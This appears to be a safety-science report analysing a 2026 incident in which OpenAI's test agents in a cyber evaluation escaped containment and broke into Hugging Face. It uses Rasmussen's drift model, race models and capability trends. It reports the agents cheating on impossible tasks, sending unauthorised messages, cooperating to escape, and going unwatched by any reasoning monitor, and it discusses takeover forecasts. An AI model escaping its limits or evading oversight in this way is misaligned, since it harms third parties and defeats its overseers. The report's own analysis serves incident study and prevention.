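Above management, OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI briefed the committee after the attack, but does not say in its report whether either body had heard about the earlier warnings. Outsiders knew very little before 16 July. The vendor knew about a weakness in its product, and Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. In describing its response, OpenAI mentions advisers, the vendor and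 affected companies, but no regulator. The files of California's Office of Emergency Services would show whether the state received a report.

The table shows the main arrows. OpenAI does not identify who made the July decisions, so placing them at the management level is an inference.

| Level | Condition or decision | What it led to | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | No known outside supervision of the test | No outside challenge to the restart | Inferred |
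| Company | Monitoring of reasoning focused on coding agents | No such monitoring of ExploitGym | Documented |
| Company | Unclear rules on stopping and restarting runs | June run continues, tests restart in July | Inferred; staff may have known their powers |
| Management | July leaders unaware of the message board's significance | Limited repairs and a quick restart | Inferred; their reasons are unpublished |
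| Management | Restart on 7 July | New runs, whose agents attack Hugging Face | Documented |
| Staff | On-call advice that the June run need not stop | Agents remain active until the 4 July outage | Inferred; OpenAI does not tie the outage to that run |
| Staff | Impossible tasks and very long reasoning | Agents look for ways to cheat | Documented |
| Staff | No monitor reading the agents' reasoning | OpenAI learns of the breach a week late | Documented, from a test after the event |
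| Hazardous process | Training rewards some probing and unauthorised messages | Similar behaviour during the test | Inferred |
| Hazardous process | Containment fails | Break-in at Hugging Face | Documented |

### Whether the attack was a result of drift

The published record does not show OpenAI's protections weakening over time under pressure, as drift would require. OpenAI switched the filters off by design, and nothing indicates that it had once monitored these evaluations and then stopped. After the July outage it tightened its controls, though not enough.

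The evidence of pressure is indirect. OpenAI describes its earlier controls as a balance between security and usefulness, and it introduced stricter ones after the attack "at the cost of research velocity". Safety and speed conflicted, but no published document shows that a deadline influenced the advice in June or the restart in July.

The weeks of warnings look more like drift. Agents broke out of their intended limits, no serious harm followed, and work continued. That resembles normalization of deviance, but different people at OpenAI may have handled each warning, and some may have been seeing the problem for the first time rather than growing used to it.

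OpenAI presents the attack largely as a surprise, the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The scale and coordination may well have been new, but OpenAI already knew about the basic hazard. It had built its controls partly to prevent unauthorised network activity, and its staff had seen agents get round them in May. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a post published the same day that they "should" have.

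A design fault fits the record best. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and a lot of time, switched off the product filters and did not monitor the agents' reasoning. Such a test needs unusually strong containment, which OpenAI did not have. This weakness could have existed from the first day of the evaluation. OpenAI then had three opportunities to find and correct it, so the failure to pass on and act on warnings matters as much as the original design. The design may also have been adequate for earlier models and become inadequate as the agents improved. In that case, the safety boundary moved without any change in OpenAI's practice.

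Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. Dated configurations of OpenAI's cyber evaluations from 2025 onwards would show whether it had removed or relaxed any protection. Messages from 27 June and 5 to 7 July would show whether anyone cited a schedule or the cost of stopping as a reason to continue. A risk assessment written before the test would help to show how far the hazard was a surprise. If it listed the danger of agents cooperating to escape and somebody accepted the risk, the danger was foreseen. Running older models in the same environment would test whether the design had ever been adequate.

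Outsiders would need much more access to gather this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work, which could take months. A commenter on the LessWrong post of METR's inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms OpenAI had set and wanted the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial decisions.

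### Similar incidents at other developers

Other developers' test agents also reached real systems in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Cases at Meta and Google involved Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. An AcciMap of those cases needs a separate column for the testing firm, and the analyst must find out whether the developer or the firm was responsible for watching the agents and stopping them.

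In all of these incidents, the test environment did not reliably separate the agents from real systems. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases also both arose in cybersecurity tests, where the developer asks a model to attack something, so a mistake in the set-up can lead to a real intrusion. The recurrence makes it less likely that the cause was peculiar to OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of drift. The developers could all have relaxed their precautions under the same competitive pressure, which would be drift, or they could all have adopted a similar way of testing that was never safe enough for agents this capable. An analyst would need to compare each company's test arrangements over time to find out which happened.

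## Estimating the commercial pressure for speed

No published document shows that a deadline or a rival influenced OpenAI's decisions before the attack on Hugging Face. "Competitive pressure" is also too vague to test, because almost any decision at a frontier developer could count as a result of it. An analyst can make it more definite by estimating how much the company would lose by delaying a release for a week (the cost gradient) and how much work its staff would save by skipping a check (the effort gradient).

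### Economic failure and unacceptable workload at an AI company

A frontier developer crosses the boundary of economic failure when it can no longer pay for the staff and computing power needed to keep its models near the highest capability. This can happen well before bankruptcy, since a company that no longer competes at the frontier may still sell older models. The simplest measure of distance from the boundary is how many months the company's cash would last at its current rate of loss. A startup that relies on investors is usually closer to the boundary than a developer inside a profitable company such as Google, so two competitors may be under quite different pressure.

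Workload becomes unacceptable when people cannot finish the checks that the company's own plans require. Signs of this would be unread transcripts, alerts that nobody investigates and tests still unfinished on the release date. Spare capacity also matters. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the three boundaries to hospitals, where efficient management had removed the slack that once absorbed surges in demand, so that a minor event in one department could hold up work in a distant one. A developer that keeps every computer and evaluator fully occupied has the same weakness. If a failed test must be rerun, the developer has to delay the release or set aside other work.

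### Measuring the cost gradient

Each week of delay is a bigger loss for a company that expects a rival to overtake it soon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Two weeks of extra testing would use up more than a quarter of a lead that short, compared with about a thirteenth of a six-month lead.

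A model's technical rank is only a rough guide to its revenue, because customers may be slow to switch or may not notice a small difference between models. A better estimate would use sales. For example, a new model might earn an extra $100 million a week while it is the best available, and $40 million a week after a rival overtakes it. If the rival's release date is fixed, a two-week delay would cost the company $200 million, because it would lose two weeks at the higher rate. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the model, and larger if they signed long contracts with the rival in the meantime.

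To make this calculation for a real company, an analyst would need its weekly revenue from each model before and after its own and its rivals' releases. Outsiders rarely see these figures. But a company that offers shares to the public must describe its business and main risks in a prospectus, which may show how much its revenue depends on recent models.

Capital commitments add to the pressure by bringing economic failure closer. They do not raise the cost of a week's delay, because payments for data centres fall due whether or not a model is late. A company with $20 billion in cash that loses $1 billion a month can last 20 months. If new commitments raise the monthly loss to $2 billion, it can last ten, and a two-month delay in revenue becomes much harder to bear. When payments begin therefore matters as much as the announced total.

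A company can also lose contracts over safety decisions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in early 2026 that the US Defense Department had cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow them in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, so restraint also attracted some customers. A fair estimate of the cost gradient has to subtract such gains. The episode is weak evidence of what slower testing costs a company, because the dispute was over how a customer could use the models.

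### Measuring the effort gradient

The effort gradient would exist even if a company had no rivals. One measure of it is the time available to check each item. If ten engineers each spend ten hours a week reviewing code, and agents increase the number of changes from 200 to 1,000 a week, the time for each change falls from 30 minutes to six. The engineers could work longer hours, slow the agents down, read less carefully, or pass some of the reviewing to another AI model. Rasmussen's account gives reason to expect the last two, since they keep the work on schedule without lengthening the engineers' hours.

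Workload alone can lead careful people to delegate. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no product to release, but they too had AI agents do much of their reading.

Delegating work to automated systems also leaves people with different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less. Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* describes this as a central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that emerged in the early 1980s. An engineer who used to look for faults in code may now have to judge whether an automated reviewer has missed any. A company that counts only the hours saved will overlook this task.

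A company could measure how well engineers check an AI reviewer's work by planting known faults in the code. It would record how many faults the AI catches alone and how many more the engineer finds after reading its report. If the engineer approves almost everything the AI approves, the company has one safeguard instead of the two it planned for.

Both gradients should also affect how a company divides its staff time and computing power, but these shares are easy to misread. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, proposes a way to monitor drift in software systems and warns that standard methods for spotting anomalies can confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk when the data are shares of a whole. A five-point fall cuts a 50 per cent share by a tenth but a 10 per cent share by half. A share can also fall while the total rises, so that if a company triples its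 computing power and halves the share for safety tests, the tests get 50 per cent more computing power than before. Whether that is enough depends on how much testing the newer models need.

### Simulating drift inside one organisation

J. Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer simulation of how an organisation might respond to these pressures over time, in *Modeling Rasmussen's dynamic modeling problem* (2021). They used system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as quantities connected by feedback loops and calculates how they change together. Their simulated organisation drifted towards the safety boundary much as Rasmussen had described, and operated at high risk of a catastrophic failure. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) explains the simulation's structure and adapts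 it to shipping companies.

The model places the operating point and the boundaries on one line, where higher is safer. The safety boundary is near the bottom, and the perceived boundary is somewhat above it. Morrison and Wears combined economic failure and workload into a single boundary at the top. As the operating point approaches the perceived boundary, safety pressure grows and pushes it back up. As it approaches the top boundary, efficiency pressure grows and pushes it down. On their own, these two feedback loops would hold the organisation at a steady position between the boundaries.

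Two further loops cause the drift by moving the boundaries themselves. Work sometimes makes an excursion, a temporary move towards danger. If an excursion passes the perceived boundary without causing an accident, managers treat it as a near miss and become more careful for a while. But because the organisation survived, they also lower the perceived boundary. Safety pressure then starts later, so the next excursion can go further. Meanwhile, the organisation has found that it can run more cheaply, and the cheaper way of working becomes the new standard for efficiency.

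An example with invented numbers shows how experience can mislead. The safety boundary is at 20, but managers believe it is at 35. An excursion to 30 does no harm, so they lower their estimate to 32. After another harmless excursion, to 27, they lower it to 29. Both excursions support the belief that they were too cautious, but their margin for error, the gap between the estimated and actual boundaries, has shrunk from 15 to 9.

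Nizar and colleagues separated workload from economic pressure, because a ship's crew and its managers on shore see different things. When managers save money by employing fewer officers, the remaining officers take shortcuts to cope and often don't report them. In the first of two scenarios, managers respond only to the excursions they can see from shore. In the second, they know what the crew is doing and take this into account when they balance safety against efficiency. Nizar and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times for each of four periods.

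| Simulated period | Average accidents, managers see part of the practice | Average accidents, managers see actual practice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The difference over one year is small compared with the variation between runs, but it is clear over longer periods. Better information reduced accidents, but the better-informed company still had about one every two years. By OpenAI's account, when its leaders restarted the cyber evaluations in July 2026, they were in a similar position to the less-informed managers.

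The percentages do not transfer to AI companies. Nizar and colleagues assumed the strengths of the pressures, used quantities without units and tested the model only in extreme scenarios. They also assumed that managers would act once informed, but the directors responsible for the *Herald* did not. The simulated company continues operating after each accident and can learn from it. For irreversible accidents, the useful result would be the time until the first one.

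### A race in which companies choose their risk

Unlike the simulation, race models include rivals who can decide to accept more danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

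A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Doing so gives the second team an expected payoff of almost *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that does not invite a rival to undercut it:

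*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.4. The second team would do so, because its payoff would be almost 0.4, against 0.3 for letting the leader win. The leader expects this and lowers its own safety to 0.4 to prevent it. If the lead were 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent, and if the lead were 0.5 or more, there would be no risk.

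Anthropic adopted a similar rule in February 2026, when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios reported that the company promised to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the policy, as in the formula, a company can be more cautious when it is further ahead. The policy shows how Anthropic reasoned about competition in advance, but it is not evidence that the company accepted a particular risk to stay ahead.

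The number of teams and what they know about each other also affect the result. In the table, enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each chooses a safety of 1/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Average chance of disaster if everyone knows all capabilities |
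|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams make a close finish more likely, and a leader that knows a rival is only a few weeks behind has a reason to cut safety. Information reduced accidents in the shipping simulation, but that information was about the company's own hazards, not its rivals' progress. An AI developer that learns more about its own near misses likewise has a reason to take more care.

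The formula cannot give a probability of disaster from Epoch's seven-week figure alone. It also requires estimates of how much a given amount of safety slows progress, how much each company minds losing, and whether a short lead on today's models predicts who would be first to a decisive one.

### When companies race towards a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks more closely at money and the number of competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if the firm succeeds.

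If more firms share the same total industry resources, each firm spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it only when the number of firms is below a critical size. Above that size, firms still race even though the expected value is negative.

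Dziuda argues in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. In an invented example, winning safely is worth 10, losing safely is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone, and its probability is 20 per cent. The expected value of achieving AGI is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If a rival achieves it at the same risk, the firm's expected value is −20. A firm that believes somebody will build AGI anyway therefore prefers to build it itself, although every firm would prefer the 0 it would get if nobody did.

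The result depends heavily on the belief that rivals will go ahead, and also on how much the firm's own entry adds to the danger. With these numbers, racing is not worthwhile if it raises the probability of catastrophe above about 27 per cent, even if the firm is certain to win. A firm that could convince its rivals that it would move slowly might do better still, because in the Chicago model they would slow down too in response.

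Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. According to the University of Chicago article, when there are few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend part of them on safety. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a well-funded developer is under less pressure to cut corners, and must also include the number of close competitors in the estimate.

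### Telling a chosen risk from drift

In a race model, a company knows the risk and accepts it to win, so safety can be low from the start. In Rasmussen's model, a company may begin with a comfortable safety margin and lose it through small savings while its managers still believe the company is safe. The difference matters for prevention because better information about hazards can correct a mistaken belief, but it will not dissuade a company that already understands the danger and thinks it has to go ahead.

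| Evidence | Expected if companies choose the risk | Expected if practice drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Safeguards change when a rival catches up or a new one enters | Safeguards weaken even while the competitors' positions stay the same |
| Records | Executives compare the risk with the cost of falling behind | Many local decisions, with no decision to lower safety overall |
| Place | Cuts fall on safeguards that delay a release | Checks also lapse in routine work that delays nothing |
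| Beliefs | Private estimates of risk match the risk taken | Managers think the safety margin is larger than it is |
| After a lead widens | The company restores safeguards | Relaxed practice remains |

A slow decline in safety is not enough to establish drift, because a race model also predicts one when a company's lead shrinks gradually and the company makes a fresh choice each time. To tell which process shortened testing before release, an analyst would need to compare the length of testing with the size of the lead at each date and with what managers thought the shorter tests would miss. The last row of the table offers a cleaner test, but leads have lasted a median of about seven weeks, and few have lasted long enough to show whether a company would rebuild its safeguards.

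Both processes can operate in one company. Executives may decide to accept a certain risk to keep up, and staff may then drift beyond it without telling them. A policy that openly permits less caution when the company has lost its lead would be evidence of a deliberate decision. If reviewers approve whatever an automated checker approves, against the company's own rules, that would be evidence of drift.

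Race models require a finish, at which one firm wins a prize large enough to justify the danger. The 17 changes of lead do not look like finishes, since the companies that lost the lead could still regain it. A race model may still describe the companies' behaviour if their leaders believe that a decisive finish is coming. In Rasmussen's model, ordinary pressure to save money and effort is enough to cause drift without a finish, but only if managers have an incomplete view of the hazard or are attending to something else.

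In both kinds of model, safety work uses up time or money. Some of it does, such as repeating a long evaluation before release. Other work may save or earn back more than it uses, for example by making an agent more reliable for customers or preventing an incident that would halt research for weeks. An estimate of commercial pressure should therefore consider each safeguard separately, because a company in a hurry has a reason to keep the safeguards that bring such benefits and drop the others.

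## How rising AI capability moves the safety boundary

Rasmussen's figure shows an organisation drifting towards a fixed safety boundary. For a frontier developer, the boundary also moves towards the organisation, because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk the same. Suppose a developer confines its agents with software that has a hidden flaw a human expert would need two days to find. An agent that can sustain only an hour of expert work will probably stay confined, but one that can sustain two days of it may get out, even though the developer hasn't relaxed any safeguards. OpenAI's test arrangements before the attack on Hugging Face may have become inadequate in this way.

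Rasmussen knew that rapid change could make old habits dangerous, though his figure of the boundaries doesn't show this. On his map of the shipping industry, he noted that shipyards kept to established practice while technology changed fast, and that captains could no longer learn everything they needed on the job.

### How a company loses its margin without relaxing anything

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst can score safeguards on a single scale, so that the safety margin is the safeguards in place minus the safeguards required. A developer has 16 and needs 10, so its margin is 6. Each quarter, its new models raise the requirement by 4, and it adds 3 to its safeguards. The margin is gone after six quarters, even though the developer has more than doubled its safeguards by then. If existing safeguards also erode by 1 a quarter, the margin is gone after three quarters.

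| Quarter | Required | In place, no erosion | Margin | In place, with erosion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 14 | 19 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 25 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| 6 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 28 | −6 |

In general, a margin *M* lasts *M* / (*r* − *s* + *e*) quarters, where *r* is the rise in the requirement each quarter, *s* is the amount the developer adds and *e* is the amount lost to erosion. If the developer added nothing and lost nothing to erosion, its margin of 6 would last a quarter and a half. Stopping the erosion in the example would make the margin last three quarters longer. To keep the margin permanently, the developer would also have to build safeguards faster or raise capability more slowly.

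Managers may believe that the margin is growing while it shrinks. If they last worked out the requirement at the start, they still compare their safeguards with 10. After one quarter without erosion, they have 19 and think their margin is 9, but the requirement has risen to 14, so the margin is 5. The safety boundary has moved while the perceived boundary has stayed where it was. Eventually the perceived boundary is too far out, a case that Rasmussen did not draw.

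Safety frameworks require stronger safeguards as capability rises, but only in steps. OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and every model between the two is labelled High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol this label, which OpenAI had first used several months and several models earlier. OpenAI reports that it strengthened its safeguards at each launch anyway. A company that did only what the label required could keep losing safety margin as its models became more capable, until one reached the next threshold.

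A single scale is a simplification. Strong filters on customer requests do not make up for weak containment of the company's own agents, so an analyst would have to do this calculation separately for each hazard.

### How fast cyber capability has risen

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra the company's first Critical model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands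 on the host computer.

Those dates record when a company judged its own models, so they are a rough measure of speed. Outside testers also found a large but uneven jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

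The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public series of measurements. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models it tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend.

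If a company reviews its safeguards once a year, the length of tasks that models can handle would multiply by 2.8 between reviews at the slower rate, and by 5.9 at the faster one. Nobody knows how to convert task length into the strength of safeguards required, so these multiples cannot be used directly in the formula. They are also uncertain for the longest tasks, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. But the trend does not depend on any one model, since the doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

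AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. As late as 2024, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, according to AISI's summary in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had broken into it. Mathur reports the run counts for that network in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

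| Network | Defences | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak; 32 steps to complete | Claude Mythos Preview first to finish, in April; a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | The later version of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened | GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

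The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, in AISI's words, "was solved the first time we used it". AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain a challenge "for much longer", according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. If specialists who measure this capability can misjudge how fast it advances, a developer's managers can too.

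Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes important limits to the result. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. One Windows security feature was off, and no people were watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the test poorly reflects what a customer could do with the public product, though it gives a reasonable idea of how much the safeguards have to hold back.

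### New models, better tools and a changed world

The safety boundary can move for different reasons, which call for different responses. The most familiar reason is a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, so a developer that switched to the successor without changing its controls would have lost safety margin as soon as it ran the new model. The developer at least knows when this happens and can test the model before giving it wider access.

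A released model can also become more capable without further training when people give it better software tools or more computing time. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, and the number used roughly measures how long the model works). Under that limit, GPT-5.5 could not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it solved that task on every attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and it thinks performance would have kept rising with more. A developer's assessment at release can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The remedy is to repeat the tests when tools improve or running costs fall, and to leave some margin for improvements that outsiders may find first.

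Finally, the world around the model changes, for example when developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained numbers so that anyone can run the models and remove their safeguards. Through most of 2025, AISI measured open models as six to ten months behind closed ones. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites AISI's work in putting the more recent lag at four to six months. He expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

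Open-weight models make the world more dangerous, because attackers gain a capability that no company can filter. But they also make a closed developer's refusals of the same requests less effective, since an attacker it turns away can use the open model. The developer could then relax that refusal and add little to the total harm. This argument does not apply to containment, because if the developer's own agents escape and attack somebody, they do additional damage regardless of which models attackers can download.

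### When a safeguard can safely be relaxed

Stronger defenders can move the boundary outwards for everyone. If hospitals and banks repair the flaws that a model can find, the same model can do less harm. In another invented example, a developer needs safeguards of 20 and has 23. After defenders repair their systems, the requirement falls to 16, so the developer can cut its safeguards to 19 and keep its margin of 3. If it made the same cut in anticipation of the repairs, its margin would be −1 until they were done.

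OpenAI planned a relaxation of this sort for Astra. It expected its safeguards at launch to create "more friction than we ultimately intend", and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A later increase in the number of people using Astra for such work would therefore not be evidence of drift. Wider access could even help to move the boundary outwards, if defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model.

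Developers can relax some safeguards without reducing protection. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A more accurate monitor could stop fewer tasks and still catch every attack that the old one caught. The safeguard would then seem less strict to anyone counting interruptions, even though it had improved.

To tell a justified relaxation of a safeguard from drift, an analyst can look for a dated record of what changed outside the company, how the company measured the change, and which hazard it affected. The record should predate the relaxation and state what would make the company tighten the safeguard again, since improved defences may not last once attackers have a better model.

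There is little evidence that defenders have gained ground. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised taking unnecessary systems off the internet, repairing flaws within hours and watching continuously for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of this was new. Organisations that have been slow to follow familiar advice may not catch up in the four to six months before an open-weight model arrives.

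### Whether AI improves safeguards fast enough

The arithmetic above assumes that safeguards grow independently of capability. A critic could object that the two are linked, because a better model is also better at safety research and security. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models", and argues that this will let safeguards scale with capability.

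There is some evidence for it. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets around them. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

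These are large improvements, but the second test reproduces an incident that OpenAI had just studied closely, so Astra may do less well on a problem nobody has anticipated. The refusal figures also don't measure how much harm each failure does. The share of requests that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of almost five. If a successful request to Astra can do five times as much damage as one to Sol, the expected damage is about the same.

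Safety research benefits from more capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. But it concludes that developers must now slow down so that prevention can catch up. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that are as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large part of the internet's computers. He runs Anthropic, one of the competing developers, and no published calculation supports his forecast.

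The AI research group EleutherAI has tried to model whether oversight keeps up. It divides the work AI does to build new AI into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, while monitoring and repair turn some uncooperative work back into cooperative work. In the model, using EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

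The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Halving the accident rate brings the share to just under 10 per cent, as does making detection and repair three to six times as effective. EleutherAI also assumes that all misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later models. That is not true today, and the assumption makes the outcome look worse. The calculation mainly shows that whether the critic is right depends on quantities nobody has measured well.

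Human checking is a more immediate constraint. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders cited OpenAI figures in a letter to the British prime minister dated 30 November 2026. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If companies have to leave the checking to other AI systems, mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI's leaders warn that there is no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems, though they also acknowledge that AI's ability to speed up its own development may run into limits.

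Even if AI eventually lets developers match every rise in capability with better safeguards, those safeguards may arrive late. Suppose the requirement again rises by 4 a quarter from a starting margin of 6, and the developer matches each rise in full, but two quarters late. The margin falls from 6 to −2 before the first new safeguard is in place, and then stays there. A developer can avoid this by building the safeguards first, or by holding a model back until they are ready.

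The critic's claim can also be tested more directly. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and running newer audits on them to see how much misbehaviour the original audits missed. If the audits done at release caught a larger share of the misbehaviour with each new generation, that would be good evidence that oversight was gaining on capability. Anthropic's published results so far show newer audits finding more misbehaviour in the same models, so detection is improving and the earlier models were less safe than they had seemed.

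## Making the safety boundary visible to developers

A developer whose safety boundary keeps moving has to locate it repeatedly, before an accident reveals where it was. Rasmussen's preferred remedy for drift, showing people the boundary they are working near, depends on this. He described three strategies and thought the right one depended on how often accidents happen and how much harm each accident does.

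### Three strategies and the AI hazards they suit

In a mature society, people tolerate very harmful accidents only if they are very rare. Rasmussen drew this relationship as a line sloping down at 45 degrees on a graph with logarithmic scales. Along that line, frequency multiplied by loss stays constant, so an accident that does ten times the damage must happen a tenth as often. Worse accidents therefore provide less experience to learn from, so people have to work out more in advance. The last column of the table applies his scheme to AI.

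| Strategy | Type of accident | How people find the boundary | Nearest AI hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Frequent and small, such as injuries at work | Count accidents and look for patterns | An agent deletes a user's files |
| Evolutionary | Occasional and serious, such as hotel fires and air crashes | Improve the design after each major accident, then monitor the defences | Test agents escape and break into a company |
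| Analytical | Too destructive to learn from, such as a nuclear meltdown | Predict how an accident could unfold, build independent protections and verify each one | A model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or people permanently lose control of AI agents |

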